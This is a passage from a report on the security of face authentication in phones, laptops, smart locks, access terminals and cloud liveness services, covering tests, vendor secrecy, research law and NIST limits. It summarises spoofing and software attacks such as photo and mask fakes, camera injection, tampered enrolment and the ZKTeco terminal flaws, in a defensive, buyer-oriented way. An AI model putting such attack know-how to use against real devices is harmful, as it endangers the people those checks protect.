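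Better software on newer phones is a weaker explanation. Samsung's S26 series shows that software does improve, but the Consumentenbond found a 69% failure rate among phones that were still on sale only a month before the mask study appeared.

The results are compatible if the mask study mostly covered phones that would have passed a consumer test. Those phones could still accept a mask because it has depth, which a photo lacks. Buyers can therefore use the consumer tests to rule out phones with poor face unlock, but they can infer little from a pass about how well a phone resists masks.

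Three of the four success rates are above Android's 40% limit for any one kind of fake. This doesn't prove that the makers broke the rules, because some of the devices may not run Android, the masks may be more elaborate than those in Android's test, and the researchers did not say they followed Android's procedure for these attacks.

### Apple's Face ID

Apple puts the chance of a wrong match at 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID and 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint reader, according to *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (2026). Like other false match rates, the Face ID figure doesn't cover photos or masks. It also understates the risk for close relatives. Apple has warned since Face ID launched in 2017 that relatives and young children are more likely to cause a false match. Identical twins have unlocked each other's phones, and a ten-year-old unlocked a parent's.

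*Apple Face ID* (Afonin, 2025) reviews the independent tests of Face ID up to 2025. Afonin writes for Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones and so has a practical interest in whether Face ID can be beaten. Soon after Face ID launched, *WIRED* hired biometric hackers, a Hollywood face-caster and a make-up artist, who tried many masks but could not reliably fool it. Days later, the Vietnamese security company Bkav published videos in which its mask unlocked an iPhone X.

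Bkav's result deserves some weight because one real success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. But the company made the mask with detailed measurements of the owner's face, controlled the demonstration and published no success rate. Later attempts by journalists and professional mask makers failed. Together, these results suggest that a mask could sometimes fool the 2017 version, at least when its makers used it, but that few people could produce one.

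In 2019, researchers at Tencent fooled the check that the owner is paying attention to the phone, so the phone could be unlocked with a sleeping owner's real face. The attack required physical access to both the phone and its owner, which a partner or housemate would have.

Afonin concludes that there are no recent, reproducible reports of anyone bypassing Face ID in the wild. That is encouraging, because Face ID has been in use for eight years and many people want to break into iPhones. However, a government agency or criminal group with a working method would have reason to keep it secret, and most of the physical tests he lists are from 2017 to 2019. There is strong, recent evidence that Face ID resists photos, because iPhones passed both consumer organisations' tests. The evidence that it resists good masks is mainly a few failed attempts on old models. The 2026 mask study doesn't fill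 this gap, because Apple may not be one of the four makers it covers.

Since November 2026, not every new iPhone that unlocks by face uses Face ID. *iPhone Duo krijgt alsnog vorm van Face ID met iOS 27.3* (Fabry, 2026) reports that iOS 27.3 gives the foldable iPhone Duo a form of face unlock that uses only the front camera and is not full Face ID. Apple told the technology site Gizmodo that the feature lacks the protections of Face ID and Touch ID, but that it considers the feature one of the most secure of its type. Apple also said that its accuracy was about the same as Touch ID's 1 in 50,000.

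That is also the limit Android sets for its lowest class. The Duo's face unlock may resist photos well, as Google's does with a similar camera. But the consumer organisations' good results for Apple predate this feature, so they are evidence only for Face ID.

### Windows Hello

The consumer tests did not cover laptops. The best-known findings about Windows Hello concern other weaknesses, in the connection to the camera and the storage of enrolled faces.

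In 2021, the security company CyberArk reported that Windows Hello accepted external cameras too readily. An attacker with physical access to a computer and a suitable infrared picture of its user could supply that picture as camera input. These requirements made the injection attack impractical on a large scale, but a determined attacker could have used it against one person.

Microsoft released a security update in July 2021 and recommended Enhanced Sign-in Security, a feature that isolates face matching from the rest of Windows and accepts pictures only from trusted cameras. CyberArk's researchers noted that the feature reduced the risk only for users with compatible hardware.

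In 2025, the German security company ERNW found a different weakness in Windows Hello. Someone with administrator rights on a computer could alter the stored face data so that their own face unlocked another user's account. An administrator can already do a great deal of damage on that computer, but in a company, Windows Hello may also sign the user in to the wider network. The attacker could then reach systems that the administrator rights did not cover.

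Enhanced Sign-in Security blocks this attack too, but many business laptops lack the hardware for it. ERNW advised companies with such laptops to switch off face sign-in and use a PIN. The advice makes sense for computers that several people share or that give access to important systems. It matters less for a home laptop with one user, where an attacker with administrator rights can usually get what they want without bypassing face sign-in.

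Microsoft's colour-camera requirement from April 2025 deals with fakes that look right only in infrared, but it doesn't protect the stored faces. A company choosing laptops should therefore check that the exact model supports Enhanced Sign-in Security with its built-in camera and that the feature is switched on, because laptops with the same version of Windows can differ on both.

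## Smart locks and access-control terminals

Anyone can try to fool a smart lock or an entrance terminal, because it faces a street or corridor, whereas an attacker has to get hold of a phone before trying to fool its face unlock. Recent tests show that some home locks open when shown a photo. Locks and terminals also have cards, codes, apps and management functions, and an attacker who can use one of those doesn't need to fool the camera.

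### The 2026 comparison of 30 home locks

The consumer associations of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei compared 30 popular smart locks from 20 brands, priced from 936 to 4,500 yuan. Three locks with face recognition opened to a photo of an enrolled user, according to OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (April 2026). 新浪网's buying guide *2026年智能门锁推荐* (2026) gives the same number. Both texts are AI-generated, so the count needs checking against the associations' own report. The finding that a photo can open some locks is better supported. On 7 May, the state broadcaster CCTV showed one tester enrolling a face and another opening the lock with a photo, according to SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*.

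Three of the 30 locks failed the photo test, but the failure rate among locks with face recognition is higher than 10% if some of the 30 lacked it. Similarly, news reports said that 12 of the 30 locks, or 40%, opened with a copied card, but only 19 came with cards, so the failure rate among those was 63%.

| Weakness | Locks affected | Locks with the feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened with a copied card | 12 | 19 | 63% |
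| Sent account details and unlocking commands unencrypted | 3 | 27 | 11% |
| Opened to a photo | 3 | Not given | At least 10% |

None of the three accounts gives the number of locks with face recognition. If there were ten, the failure rate was 30%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 60% because the sample is so small. Locks may still do better than phones. A photo unlocked about two-thirds of the phones in the British and Dutch tests, and the locks' failure rate would match that only if four or five of them had face recognition.

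The comparison with phones is rough, because the organisations used different photos and procedures. The Chinese testers also made their photo specifically for the test, so their result doesn't show that a picture from social media would open the same locks.

新浪网 lists the brands that failed, but its guide is AI-generated and so a poor reason to rule a brand out. The lists suggest that faults tend to occur together, so a maker that gets the face check wrong may well have been careless elsewhere. One brand appears under all three weaknesses and three others under two, although a brand may have had more than one lock in the test.

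### Why a lock maker would accept more fakes

Wei Mingran, deputy director of the testing centre, told Chinese media that some makers lower the face recognition threshold so the door opens faster. Locks with a higher threshold are more secure but take slightly longer to open.

Wei's explanation makes the most sense for the liveness threshold. A good photo of the owner would usually pass face matching even at a strict setting, so lowering the matching threshold mainly lets in other people.

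Loosening a lock's liveness detection can make it only slightly faster for the owner but much easier to open with a photo. For example, a hypothetical lock checks five pictures a second and opens as soon as one passes liveness detection. At a strict setting, each picture has a 50% chance of passing if it shows the owner and a 1% chance if it shows a photo. At a loose setting, those chances are 90% and 10%. The loose setting cuts the owner's average wait from 0.4 seconds to about 0.2. But someone who holds up a photo for three seconds now has a 79% chance of getting in, up from 14%, if the pictures are independent.

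Owners notice every day if a lock is slow, but they may never find out that it accepts photos. Reviews and returns therefore encourage manufacturers to make face checks less strict, and only testing with fake faces gives them a reason to make the checks stricter.

China's market regulator had already found that photos could open some face-recognition locks, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s ‘Smart Locks’ Are Vulnerable to Hackers, CCTV Reports*.

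### Cards, fingerprints and advertised protection

Copied cards are probably a more common weakness than photos. Wei said that some cards use weak encryption and that a person can copy one just by getting close to it. A better face check would add little security for a household with such a card. The associations advise owners to switch off card unlocking, which families don't need if they already use faces or fingerprints.

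The same three associations had found this fault in an earlier comparison of 38 locks from 28 brands. Testers could copy the cards of 24 locks, or 63%, according to 环球网's *智能门锁比较试验 超八成可用假指纹解锁*. The rate was the same among the 19 locks with cards in 2026. If some of the 38 earlier locks had no card, the earlier rate was higher. Copyable cards were still common in 2026 despite years of publicity.

Fake fingerprints opened 32 of the 38 locks in the earlier test, including all 14 that were said to recognise a live finger. Similar claims about faces therefore call for caution. The associations now recommend locks that check the shape of the face with a depth camera or a pair of infrared cameras. This is sensible advice against photos, but a label such as "3D face recognition" shows only which parts the maker says it used, so a buyer still needs a test result for the exact model.

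Wei told the Beijing newspaper 北京晚报 (2024) that shoppers can't easily judge a lock's quality from its appearance or a sales pitch. Wei recommended using the regulator's annual spot checks and the consumer associations' comparisons instead.

### The new Chinese lock standard

China's national standard for burglary-resistant locks, GB 21556.2-2025, took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Code of China's *Technical requirements for lock safety* (2025). It grades locks from A to C, with C the highest. Electronic locks must withstand electromagnetic interference, lock out users after wrong attempts and encrypt information, according to 张阳 (2026), in *新国标落地,千元档华为智能门锁 M2安全又好用*. A grade A lock must survive 30,000 openings and closings, a grade B lock 60,000 and a grade C lock 100,000.

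Zhang Yang's article, which promotes a Huawei lock, calls the standard the industry's first mandatory national one. That seems exaggerated, because in 2024 the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation was already applying mandatory requirements from an older national standard, GB 21556-2008, in its spot checks of smart locks. For those checks, inspectors take six locks of the same model from a factory, shop or online platform, test four and keep two in reserve. This is a better safeguard than testing a sample that the maker picked.

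The requirements that Zhang Yang lists do not limit how many photos or masks a lock may accept. A grade also combines many properties, and a strong bolt is no evidence that the camera resists spoofing. A buyer who cares about spoofing should therefore ask for the test report behind a C grade and check which kinds of fake the testers used, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

If the lockout requirement applies to faces as well as codes, it should help against fakes that work only some of the time, but it won't stop a photo that works on the first attempt.

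The 2026 comparison is weak evidence about the new standard, because its results came out within weeks of the date the standard took effect and the locks may have been older stock. It is better evidence about a separate, voluntary cybersecurity specification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2024), which took effect in April 2025. A year later, three of the 27 locks that could go online still sent passwords and unlocking commands without encryption.

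### A courier's face in Hangzhou

In November 2026, a woman in Hangzhou reported that a courier had opened her family's front door with face recognition. She was in a bedroom with a child when the lock announced that it was open, according to 快科技's *女子称陌生快递员刷脸打开自家智能门锁* (2026). The lock had earlier opened for her mother-in-law, who had never enrolled either. Customer service had advised setting the lock up again. The woman has complained to 12315, China's consumer hotline, and the case is unresolved.

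If the account is right, this was a false match rather than a spoof, because the courier wore no disguise and wasn't trying to deceive the system. Liveness detection would have been correct to pass the courier as a live person.

Even a good lock can falsely match a stranger. Suppose a lock wrongly matches one stranger in 50,000 to any one enrolled face, and a family has enrolled three people. A given stranger then has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of opening the door. If the lock scans 300 different strangers a year, the family can expect a false match about once in 55 years. Among a million such families, there would be about 18,000 false matches a year.

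It is harder to attribute the lock's opening to chance when it happens for two unenrolled people instead of one. The mother-in-law may resemble an enrolled son or grandchild, as relatives are more likely to match, but this doesn't explain the courier. The matching threshold may be very low, or the lock may have stored a poor enrolment picture that resembles many faces. The fault may also be simpler, such as a door that had not locked properly. Someone would have to examine the lock and its log to find the cause.

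A repair shop might also find nothing wrong, because faults in electronic locks, according to Wei, tend to be occasional and to appear after a period of use. 快科技 advises owners in this position to switch off face recognition, keep any video and the purchase records, and ask the seller to test the lock. It also suggests checking whether the lock rejects family members who have not enrolled. Anyone can do this at home, and it is a fairly demanding test because relatives often look alike. A few correct rejections don't establish that the false match rate is low, but one wrong acceptance is a good reason to stop using the feature.

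### Masks at payment terminals and airport gates

The best-known mask tests of public terminals are from 2019. In December of that year, *Fortune* reported that Kneron, an American AI company, had used high-quality masks to pay through Alipay and WeChat terminals in shops in Asia. Kneron's team also got past a self-boarding gate at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam with a photo on a phone screen. The masks did not fool an iPhone X.

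Kneron sold face recognition technology, so it gained from showing that other companies' products were weak. It also chose which terminals to test, and the report gave no success rates. The results show that attacks on terminals in public use were possible at the time, but they are now seven years old, so a buyer can't use them to judge the current versions.

Later, in the enrolment study described earlier, three entrance terminals for offices and factories admitted people wearing a copy of an insider's pattern. That attack needs an insider who can enrol a face, but flaws in a terminal's software can let an outsider enrol one too.

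### Opening a door without deceiving the camera

Besides comparing faces, an access-control terminal usually stores the list of enrolled people, often with their photos, and keeps a log of entries. It also receives commands from a management server and sends the signal that releases the door. An attacker who can add a name to the list or send the release signal directly can get in even if the face check works perfectly.

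*Identified and Authorized* (2020), by the security company Trend Micro, examined four systems, from ZKTeco, Hikvision, Telpo and Megvii. In some cases, the camera accepted a still picture on a phone screen. Some systems also had weaknesses unrelated to face recognition, such as hardware ports that a visitor could reach, or network data sent without encryption or with too little protection. Depending on the system, an attacker could register new users, gain administrator rights or copy the photos of enrolled staff.

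In June 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in a terminal made by ZKTeco, a large Chinese manufacturer. The terminal accepts faces, passwords, electronic passes and QR codes.

| Type of flaw | Number | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries that accept hostile input (SQL injection) | 6 | Enter as a valid user with a forged QR code, or read stored data |
| Memory errors (buffer overflow) | 7 | Run their own code and take full control |
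| System commands that accept hostile input | 5 | Take full control |
| Unauthorised writing of files | 4 | Add a person to the list of users, or install a hidden way back in |
| Unauthorised reading of files | 2 | Copy biometric data and protected passwords |

Twelve of the 24 flaws, those in the second and third rows, could give an attacker full control. The 24 flaws come from fewer separate mistakes, because the same careless handling of input can cause a flaw in several places. The public vulnerability database groups the flaws under six entries, CVE-2023-3938 to CVE-2023-3943.

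The forged QR code is the clearest example of an attack that opens the door without face authentication. The terminal never compares the attacker with anyone, so its false match rate and APCER are irrelevant to this attack. Keeping the terminal off the main company network makes most of the other attacks harder, but it doesn't stop this one, because the attacker shows the code to the terminal in person.

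An attacker who adds themselves as a user is harder to detect, because they then pass the face check with their own live face and the log shows an ordinary entry. Only someone who compares the user list with the staff register would notice the extra name, so operators should compare the two regularly.

### From stolen photos to a spoof

Software flaws can also help an attacker deceive the camera. Kaspersky's researchers pointed out that someone who copies an enrolled user's photo from the terminal could print it and show it to the same terminal, though they said this would work only with heat detection switched off. The attack therefore requires both a leaked photo and a liveness check that accepts it.

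An enrolment photo is a good starting point for a fake because it shows the face from the front, in even light, and the product has already accepted it as a reference. An attacker may also be able to use it against other services, such as the employee's bank if it uses face checks. In the tests of cloud services, one photo of the victim was enough to make a successful synthetic face. A company can't cancel a stolen enrolment photo as it would a stolen pass, because the employee can't change their face.

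Terminals that delete the photos and keep only the lists of numbers used for matching reduce this risk, but staff can then no longer check the photos for tampered enrolments. An operator could instead keep the photos on a separate, well-protected server, so that staff could still check them without the terminal storing them.

### One terminal under several brands

Other companies sell ZKTeco's hardware under their own names. The public entries for the 24 flaws list ZKTeco's ProFace X and two models from the brand Smartec, and add that other devices may be affected. An owner who searches for the brand name on the terminal may therefore find no warning, even if the device runs the same software.

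Resale also complicates repairs. Even if ZKTeco fixes a flaw in its own firmware, a reseller has to adapt and distribute the update, and someone has to install it on each terminal. Kaspersky told ZKTeco about its findings before publishing them, but at publication it did not know whether the company had released any fixes. A buyer or owner should ask the seller who made the device, which firmware version it runs and which version fixes each of the six entries. A seller's assurance that its product is not on the list is not enough, because the list is admittedly incomplete.

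## Why closed products are hard to audit

A bank's face login is harder to check than a smart lock, which anyone can buy and test with a photo. Most of the login system runs on servers that only the bank and its vendor can inspect. An outside tester sends in a picture or video and gets back only a score or a yes or no. The vendor's terms may forbid the test, and the vendor may replace the model a week later. If the tester publishes the result without naming the vendor, buyers can't use it to choose a product.

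### One answer from several checks

Suppose a tester uses synthetic faces to try to log in to volunteers' accounts in a banking app, and 2 of 100 attempts succeed. Liveness detection or face matching may have stopped the other 98. So may the bank's fraud rules, which look for things like an unfamiliar phone or a suspicious network address. Two hypothetical products could both give this result:

| | Product A | Product B |
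|---|---|---|
| Fakes that pass liveness detection | 2% | 40% |
| Of those, fakes that pass matching | 100% | 100% |
| Of those, attempts that pass the fraud rules | 100% | 5% |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |

Product B is much more dangerous. Its fraud rules may have rejected most attempts only because every attempt came from the tester's new phone. A criminal who can make an attempt look like an ordinary customer's would succeed 40% of the time.

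Some vendors build checks for suspicious behaviour into the face service. Microsoft lets developers attach an identifier to all attempts by the same person, and blocks the identifier after too many suspicious ones. In August 2025, it added risk assessments that include checks on the user's internet address. These measures make sense against someone who tries one photo after another. But a tester working through a bank's app may not know whether the 30th attempt failed because the service detected the fake or because it had stopped accepting attempts.

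Li and colleagues could see more because they paid for direct access to the cloud services. Some vendors returned separate results for liveness detection and matching, and others combined them. The researchers could still only speculate about why one kind of fake worked better on some services than on others. When one vendor's movement check returned errors, they had to ask customer service, which attributed them to the video encoding. Someone testing through an app might have counted those errors as blocked attacks.

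A tester can narrow down why a product rejected the fakes by sending it a genuine video of the volunteer through the same route. If the product rejects the genuine video too, its rejection of the fakes is poor evidence that it can recognise them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. Such results are useful for finding out whether an attack works today, but much less useful for predicting whether an attack that fails today will still fail after a bank relaxes a fraud rule.

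### Results that go out of date

AWS publishes more about its liveness tests than many vendors do. According to AWS, the service rejected all 900 Level 1 attacks and all 750 Level 2 attacks in iBeta's tests at a threshold of 50, and accepted all 550 genuine attempts.

These figures come from a document covering the release current on 27 November 2023. Ten days later, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves Face Liveness accuracy and user experience* (2023) announced a new version with a more accurate model. Customers had to update their apps to get the new interface, but apparently not the new model. In July 2025, AWS announced further accuracy improvements, along with the setting that omits the coloured lights. The figures therefore predate at least one change to the service and possibly two. Neither announcement included an error rate from before or after the change.

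The updates probably improved the service overall, but an update that helps on average can still make some things worse. *HAPI* (2022) compared the output of commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022 and found that many updates fixed some errors while adding others. On one collection of faces, 3% of the answers from Microsoft's emotion recognition changed, although its accuracy stayed almost the same. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) found that the change in one type of error could be larger than the overall change. A liveness service could likewise keep an overall error rate of 1% while starting to accept a mask that it used to reject.

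Both studies are dated, and neither tested liveness detection or face matching. *HAPI* found much larger changes in speech recognition than in facial emotion recognition, which Microsoft retired in 2022. The two studies show that commercial services can change in ways that an overall accuracy figure hides, but they don't measure how much today's face services change.

Vendors now handle matching differently from liveness detection. Microsoft gives its matching models version names, and the newest in its change log, which runs to March 2026, dates from February 2021. On Amazon Rekognition, a stored collection of faces keeps the version of the matching model it started with, according to an answer on AWS's forum, *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*. A matching test may therefore stay relevant for years if the customer hasn't moved to a newer model.

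Liveness models change more often because an old model may have weaknesses that attackers have learned to exploit. Microsoft "regularly upgrades" its liveness detection and tells customers always to use the latest model. Testers can record the model version that its service returns with each result, but the change log lists releases of the software kit, not the liveness model. For example, iBeta's *Microsoft PAD Retest Confirmation Letter* (2025) names liveness model version 2024-11-15, which does not appear in the log.

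According to AWS's *Versions*, customers can set which versions of the challenge they accept. The challenge is the task the user has to perform, and fixing its version may not fix the model that judges the video. Veridas, a smaller vendor, is more open. It disclosed in its release notes that version 3.26 of its face software introduced a new anti-spoofing model, so a buyer can at least see that a test of version 3.25 is out of date.

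### What the vendors' terms allow

The AWS service terms of 11 May 2026 let customers run and publish benchmarks if they disclose "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark". This is good scientific practice when comparing accuracy, but a researcher reporting a successful attack could have to publish instructions for fooling a service that banks still use. Leaving out the details to protect those banks' customers might break the terms.

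AWS also bars customers from trying to "reverse engineer, disassemble, or decompile" its services, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such contracts. Customers can therefore test what the service does but may not examine its internal workings to explain the results.

Another clause could affect repeat tests, because it lets AWS store material that customers send to Rekognition and use it to improve the service unless they opt out. If a tester submits a set of fakes and AWS trains a new model on them, the new model may do well on those fakes without getting any better at detecting others. Testers should therefore opt out or make new fakes for each round.

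Customers have to register to use Microsoft's face verification, and Microsoft grants access at its "sole discretion" to customers who work directly with its account teams. In March 2026, Microsoft still limited the face service to customers and partners it manages.

Approved customers must also follow Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*. Its September 2024 wording prohibits anything that directly helps with "probing weaknesses of facial liveness detection" to get past it. The wording doesn't make clear whether this covers tests meant only to measure the service, so a researcher who depends on Microsoft's approval has reason to be careful. Microsoft does allow someone who notices a fake the service missed to recreate the attack before reporting it. The report goes into a private support request, which helps Microsoft fix the problem but doesn't inform other customers.

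Microsoft has offered academics and independent testers a separate way to request access, by email, for work of public benefit such as measuring accuracy across demographic groups. In the forum post *cannot access liveness endpoint*, Liss (2025), who has no company affiliation, reported sending a detailed request and receiving no response. One forum post is weak evidence about how Microsoft treats researchers in general, and a reply may have come later. But if a vendor can choose its testers, a lack of published attacks on its service is not much evidence that the service is secure.

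### The law on good-faith testing

People can authorize tests of their own phone or lock. Testing a bank's login also involves the bank's server, and a volunteer who owns the account can't authorize tests of the server. This may be one reason there are more public tests of phones than of banking apps.

In the United States, the main criminal risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy is not a defence written into the law, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a vendor from suing. Copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software, but exempts good-faith security research. The Librarian of Congress renewed that exemption for three years in October 2024, but it gives no protection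 under other laws.

Newer legislation has not filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security research done with AI. The bills regulate AI developers, not researchers, so they don't make such research illegal, but they could still affect it indirectly. For example, a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a developer that responds by blocking suspicious requests may also block legitimate testers.

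British researchers have less protection, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no general defence for good-faith research. Computer Weekly reported that 80% of security professionals in a 2020 survey by CyberUp, which campaigns to change the law, worried that they could be prosecuted for doing their jobs. In December 2025, it reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised a defence for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". By May 2026 the government planned to include this defence in its National Security Bill.

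The proposed safeguards are so strict that the defence would hardly help anyone who tests face authentication. People briefed on the plans told The Record that it would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would also have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a weakness, so they couldn't measure how often fakes succeed.

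The government is reportedly worried that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The comparison is fair, though the representatives want a broader defence for their own work. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

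### Small samples and real accounts

Even when researchers have permission, a realistic test is expensive. Custom masks like those in the August 2026 phone study cost about $2,000 each, so a set for ten volunteers would cost about $20,000, not including phones or anyone's pay. Researchers therefore tend to test only a few people and devices, which leaves wide ranges of uncertainty in their results.

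Researchers also can't ethically attack a stranger's account. Li and colleagues tested four customer apps using newly opened accounts from five volunteers per app, all from a university. One person could take part for several apps, so the tests may have involved fewer than 20 people. New accounts are not typical of bank customers' accounts. Fraud rules may be stricter for a new account than for one used for ten years, or there may be less history to compare an attack with.

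Small samples also make the counting rule important. The same study tested vendors' demonstration apps with five victims each and counted an attack as successful only if more than three of the five attempts worked. Under that rule, an app that accepted three of the five fakes would have counted as resisting the attack. The consumer organisations that test phones, by contrast, fail a phone as soon as a photo unlocks it.

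### Unnamed vendors and unpublished failures

Li and colleagues replaced the vendors' names with codes to reduce the risk to users. This makes sense when a vendor hasn't yet fixed a weakness, because criminals could use its name to work out which apps to attack. But a bank using one of the vulnerable services could read the study without realising that it should act. A vendor that did well also gains nothing, since buyers can't distinguish it from the others. People in the industry can guess some of the names because the study describes each vendor's market position, but a guess wouldn't be a good reason to cancel a contract.

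Zhang and colleagues handled this better in their study of mobile apps, naming the apps only after the vendors had fixed the reported faults. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has acted. This puts pressure on slow vendors, but a deadline is harder to apply to a weakness in a liveness model, which may take much longer to fix than a coding error. A deadline is also risky for terminals that several companies sell under their own brands, because some owners may never receive the update.

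Vendors choose which laboratory results to publish. If 20 vendors take a test and eight fail, buyers may see only the 12 letters reporting a pass and conclude that nearly every product passes. Without naming any client, laboratories could publish how many products they test each year and how many fail at the first attempt. This would give buyers a better idea of how hard the test is to pass.

### Secrecy and its critics

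Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. Hiding similarity scores from users, for example, makes attacks like the one by Kim and colleagues much harder. Attackers could also use a published threshold to learn how good a fake has to be. Testers also withhold details, as NIST did with some of the kinds of fake it used.

Researchers can reply that criminals already have the access they need, since they can download an app, open accounts, try different fakes and ignore the terms of service. Li and colleagues fooled commercial services without inside knowledge. Strict terms mainly deter people who follow rules, so they reduce honest testing more than attacks.

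Critics of secrecy also cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle applies only partly to face authentication, because a face is not a secret key and an attacker with a copy of the liveness model could test fakes against it in private until one worked. Keeping the model secret therefore gives some protection, but a product that depends on this secrecy becomes easier to spoof if the model leaks.

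The case for secrecy is much weaker for version numbers, test dates and overall error rates, none of which help anyone make a better fake. There is more reason to withhold error rates for each kind of attack, because an attacker would choose the kind with the highest rate. NIST's report gives error rates for some kinds of fake without identifying them. As a similar compromise, a vendor could publish its worst error rate without naming the attack. Buyers would learn how often the product fails against that attack, while attackers would still have to work out which one it is.

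### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper access for auditors | Testers can't tell which check stopped an attack | A leak could help attackers |
| Legal protection for testers | Fear of prosecution | Does not give access to a closed service |
| Bug bounties | Lack of permission and money | Do not measure how often attacks succeed |
| Published failure rates | Buyers see mostly good results | Hard to compare unless the tests match |
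| Repeat tests after updates | Old results | Small tests miss small changes |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's inner workings, which allows them to run stronger attacks, and to read documents such as the developer's own test results. For face authentication, it would already help a lot if auditors could see the result of each check, the threshold and the model version. They could then tell Product A from Product B without a copy of the model. Full access is more useful for finding the worst attack that a product would accept, but it requires the auditor to protect the model as carefully as the vendor does.

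Legal protection would probably lead to more independent tests, especially by people without a large organisation behind them. But it wouldn't require Microsoft to approve a tester or AWS to reveal which model it runs. Governments would have to regulate access separately.

Bounties give outsiders permission to attack and a reason to report what they find. They can also reveal flaws too rare for a laboratory test to find, as FaceTec's bounty did. Buyers would learn more from a bounty if someone other than the vendor judged the attempts, and if the vendor published the number of flaws found and the time taken to fix them instead of a success rate.

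Published failure rates would help buyers most, provided they come from planned tests. A vendor can't calculate these rates from ordinary traffic, because a successful fake looks like a genuine customer. The vendor can count the attacks it blocked, but a high count may mean that the product is good or just that many people attack it.

Small repeat tests already exist. In spring 2025, iBeta retested Microsoft's liveness detection on one iPhone at the company's request. The test used six people and 330 attacks, with a mix of Level 1 and Level 2 fakes, and none succeeded. This is good evidence that the new model had no large new weakness to these fakes on that phone, but the test could easily have missed a small one. If the true success rate had risen to 0.5%, there would still have been about a one in five chance that all 330 attacks would fail, assuming they were independent. iBeta made at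 most 30 attempts with any single kind of fake, and zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Detecting small changes takes far more attempts. A laboratory would need roughly 770 attacks on each version, about as many as in a full Level 2 test, to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3%. Vendors are unlikely to pay for that after every update. A cheaper arrangement would be a small retest after each model change and a full test once a year, with the model version and result published whether the product passes or fails. Publishing these would reveal little that attackers could use and would let buyers see how old the evidence was.

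## Deciding how far to rely on a product

A buyer rarely has complete evidence about a face authentication product, but may not need it. How far to rely on the product depends on who is likely to attack, which attacks they can use and what else protects the door or account. A lock that opens to an expensive mask may be good enough for a garden shed, but a bank login that accepts one fake in 100 may be too weak, because criminals can try fakes on thousands of accounts.

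### A review in five steps

1. State what the face check protects, who is likely to attack it and what a success is worth to them.
2. List the points of attack open to that attacker: fakes shown to the camera, injected images, enrolment, the matching model and the surrounding software. Add every way in that skips the face check, such as a card or a password reset.
3. Find the test evidence for each one, and note the version, device, threshold and number of attempts.
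4. Mark each one as tested, partly tested or untested. A vendor's assurance without a test behind it counts as untested.
5. Decide what else could stop the attack where the evidence is missing or weak. If nothing could, limit what a successful face check allows, or don't use the product for this purpose.

It helps to finish the second step before reading the vendor's material, which will naturally dwell on the attacks that the product resisted.

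Suppose a hypothetical bank wants existing customers to approve large transfers with a selfie, which a vendor's server checks. Its review might look like this:

| Point of attack | Evidence the bank has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, screens and masks | Laboratory letter for the previous version, on two phones | Partly tested |
| Worn patterns | None | Untested |
| Injected video | Laboratory letter for the current version, 600 attempts | Tested |
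| Replacing the reference face | None, and customers can do it after a password reset | Untested |
| App and server software | Security review of the current version | Tested |

The most urgent problem is that an attacker who resets a customer's password could enrol a new reference face and approve transfers with it, however well the product detects fakes. The bank can fix this without the vendor, for example by requiring a branch visit before a new face can approve transfers. Worn patterns are less urgent, because an attacker who wants money from many accounts would probably prefer injection.

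### What NIST requires

The most useful official benchmark is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). NIST writes them for the US government's online services, so private companies such as banks don't have to follow them, and they don't cover physical access, such as unlocking doors.

NIST doesn't allow logins that rely on a face alone. The user must also have a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a secret key, and the service must always offer a way to log in without biometrics. NIST's reasons are that a face isn't secret and that a false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation.

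NIST sets separate rules for identity proofing, which means checking who a new customer is. The table compares the two sets of limits.

| | Login | Remote identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Genuine users whom matching rejects | Under 5% (recommended) | At most 1% |
| Fakes that the whole system accepts (IAPAR) | Under 7% (recommended) | Under 7% |
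| Liveness detection for faces | Required | Required |
| Checks on the camera or device | Recommended, but required if a server does the matching | Required |
| Analysis of images for forgery | Not specified | Required |

A product may allow five failed login attempts in a row, or ten if its liveness detection meets the 7% limit. After that, it must make the user wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must switch off face login after 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection. NIST also recommends matching faces on the user's device, because an attack on a central server could affect many more people.

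The 7% limit is as lenient as Android's for Class 3. At that success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time. That would be unacceptable for a face check on its own, but is easier to justify when the attacker also needs the customer's phone.

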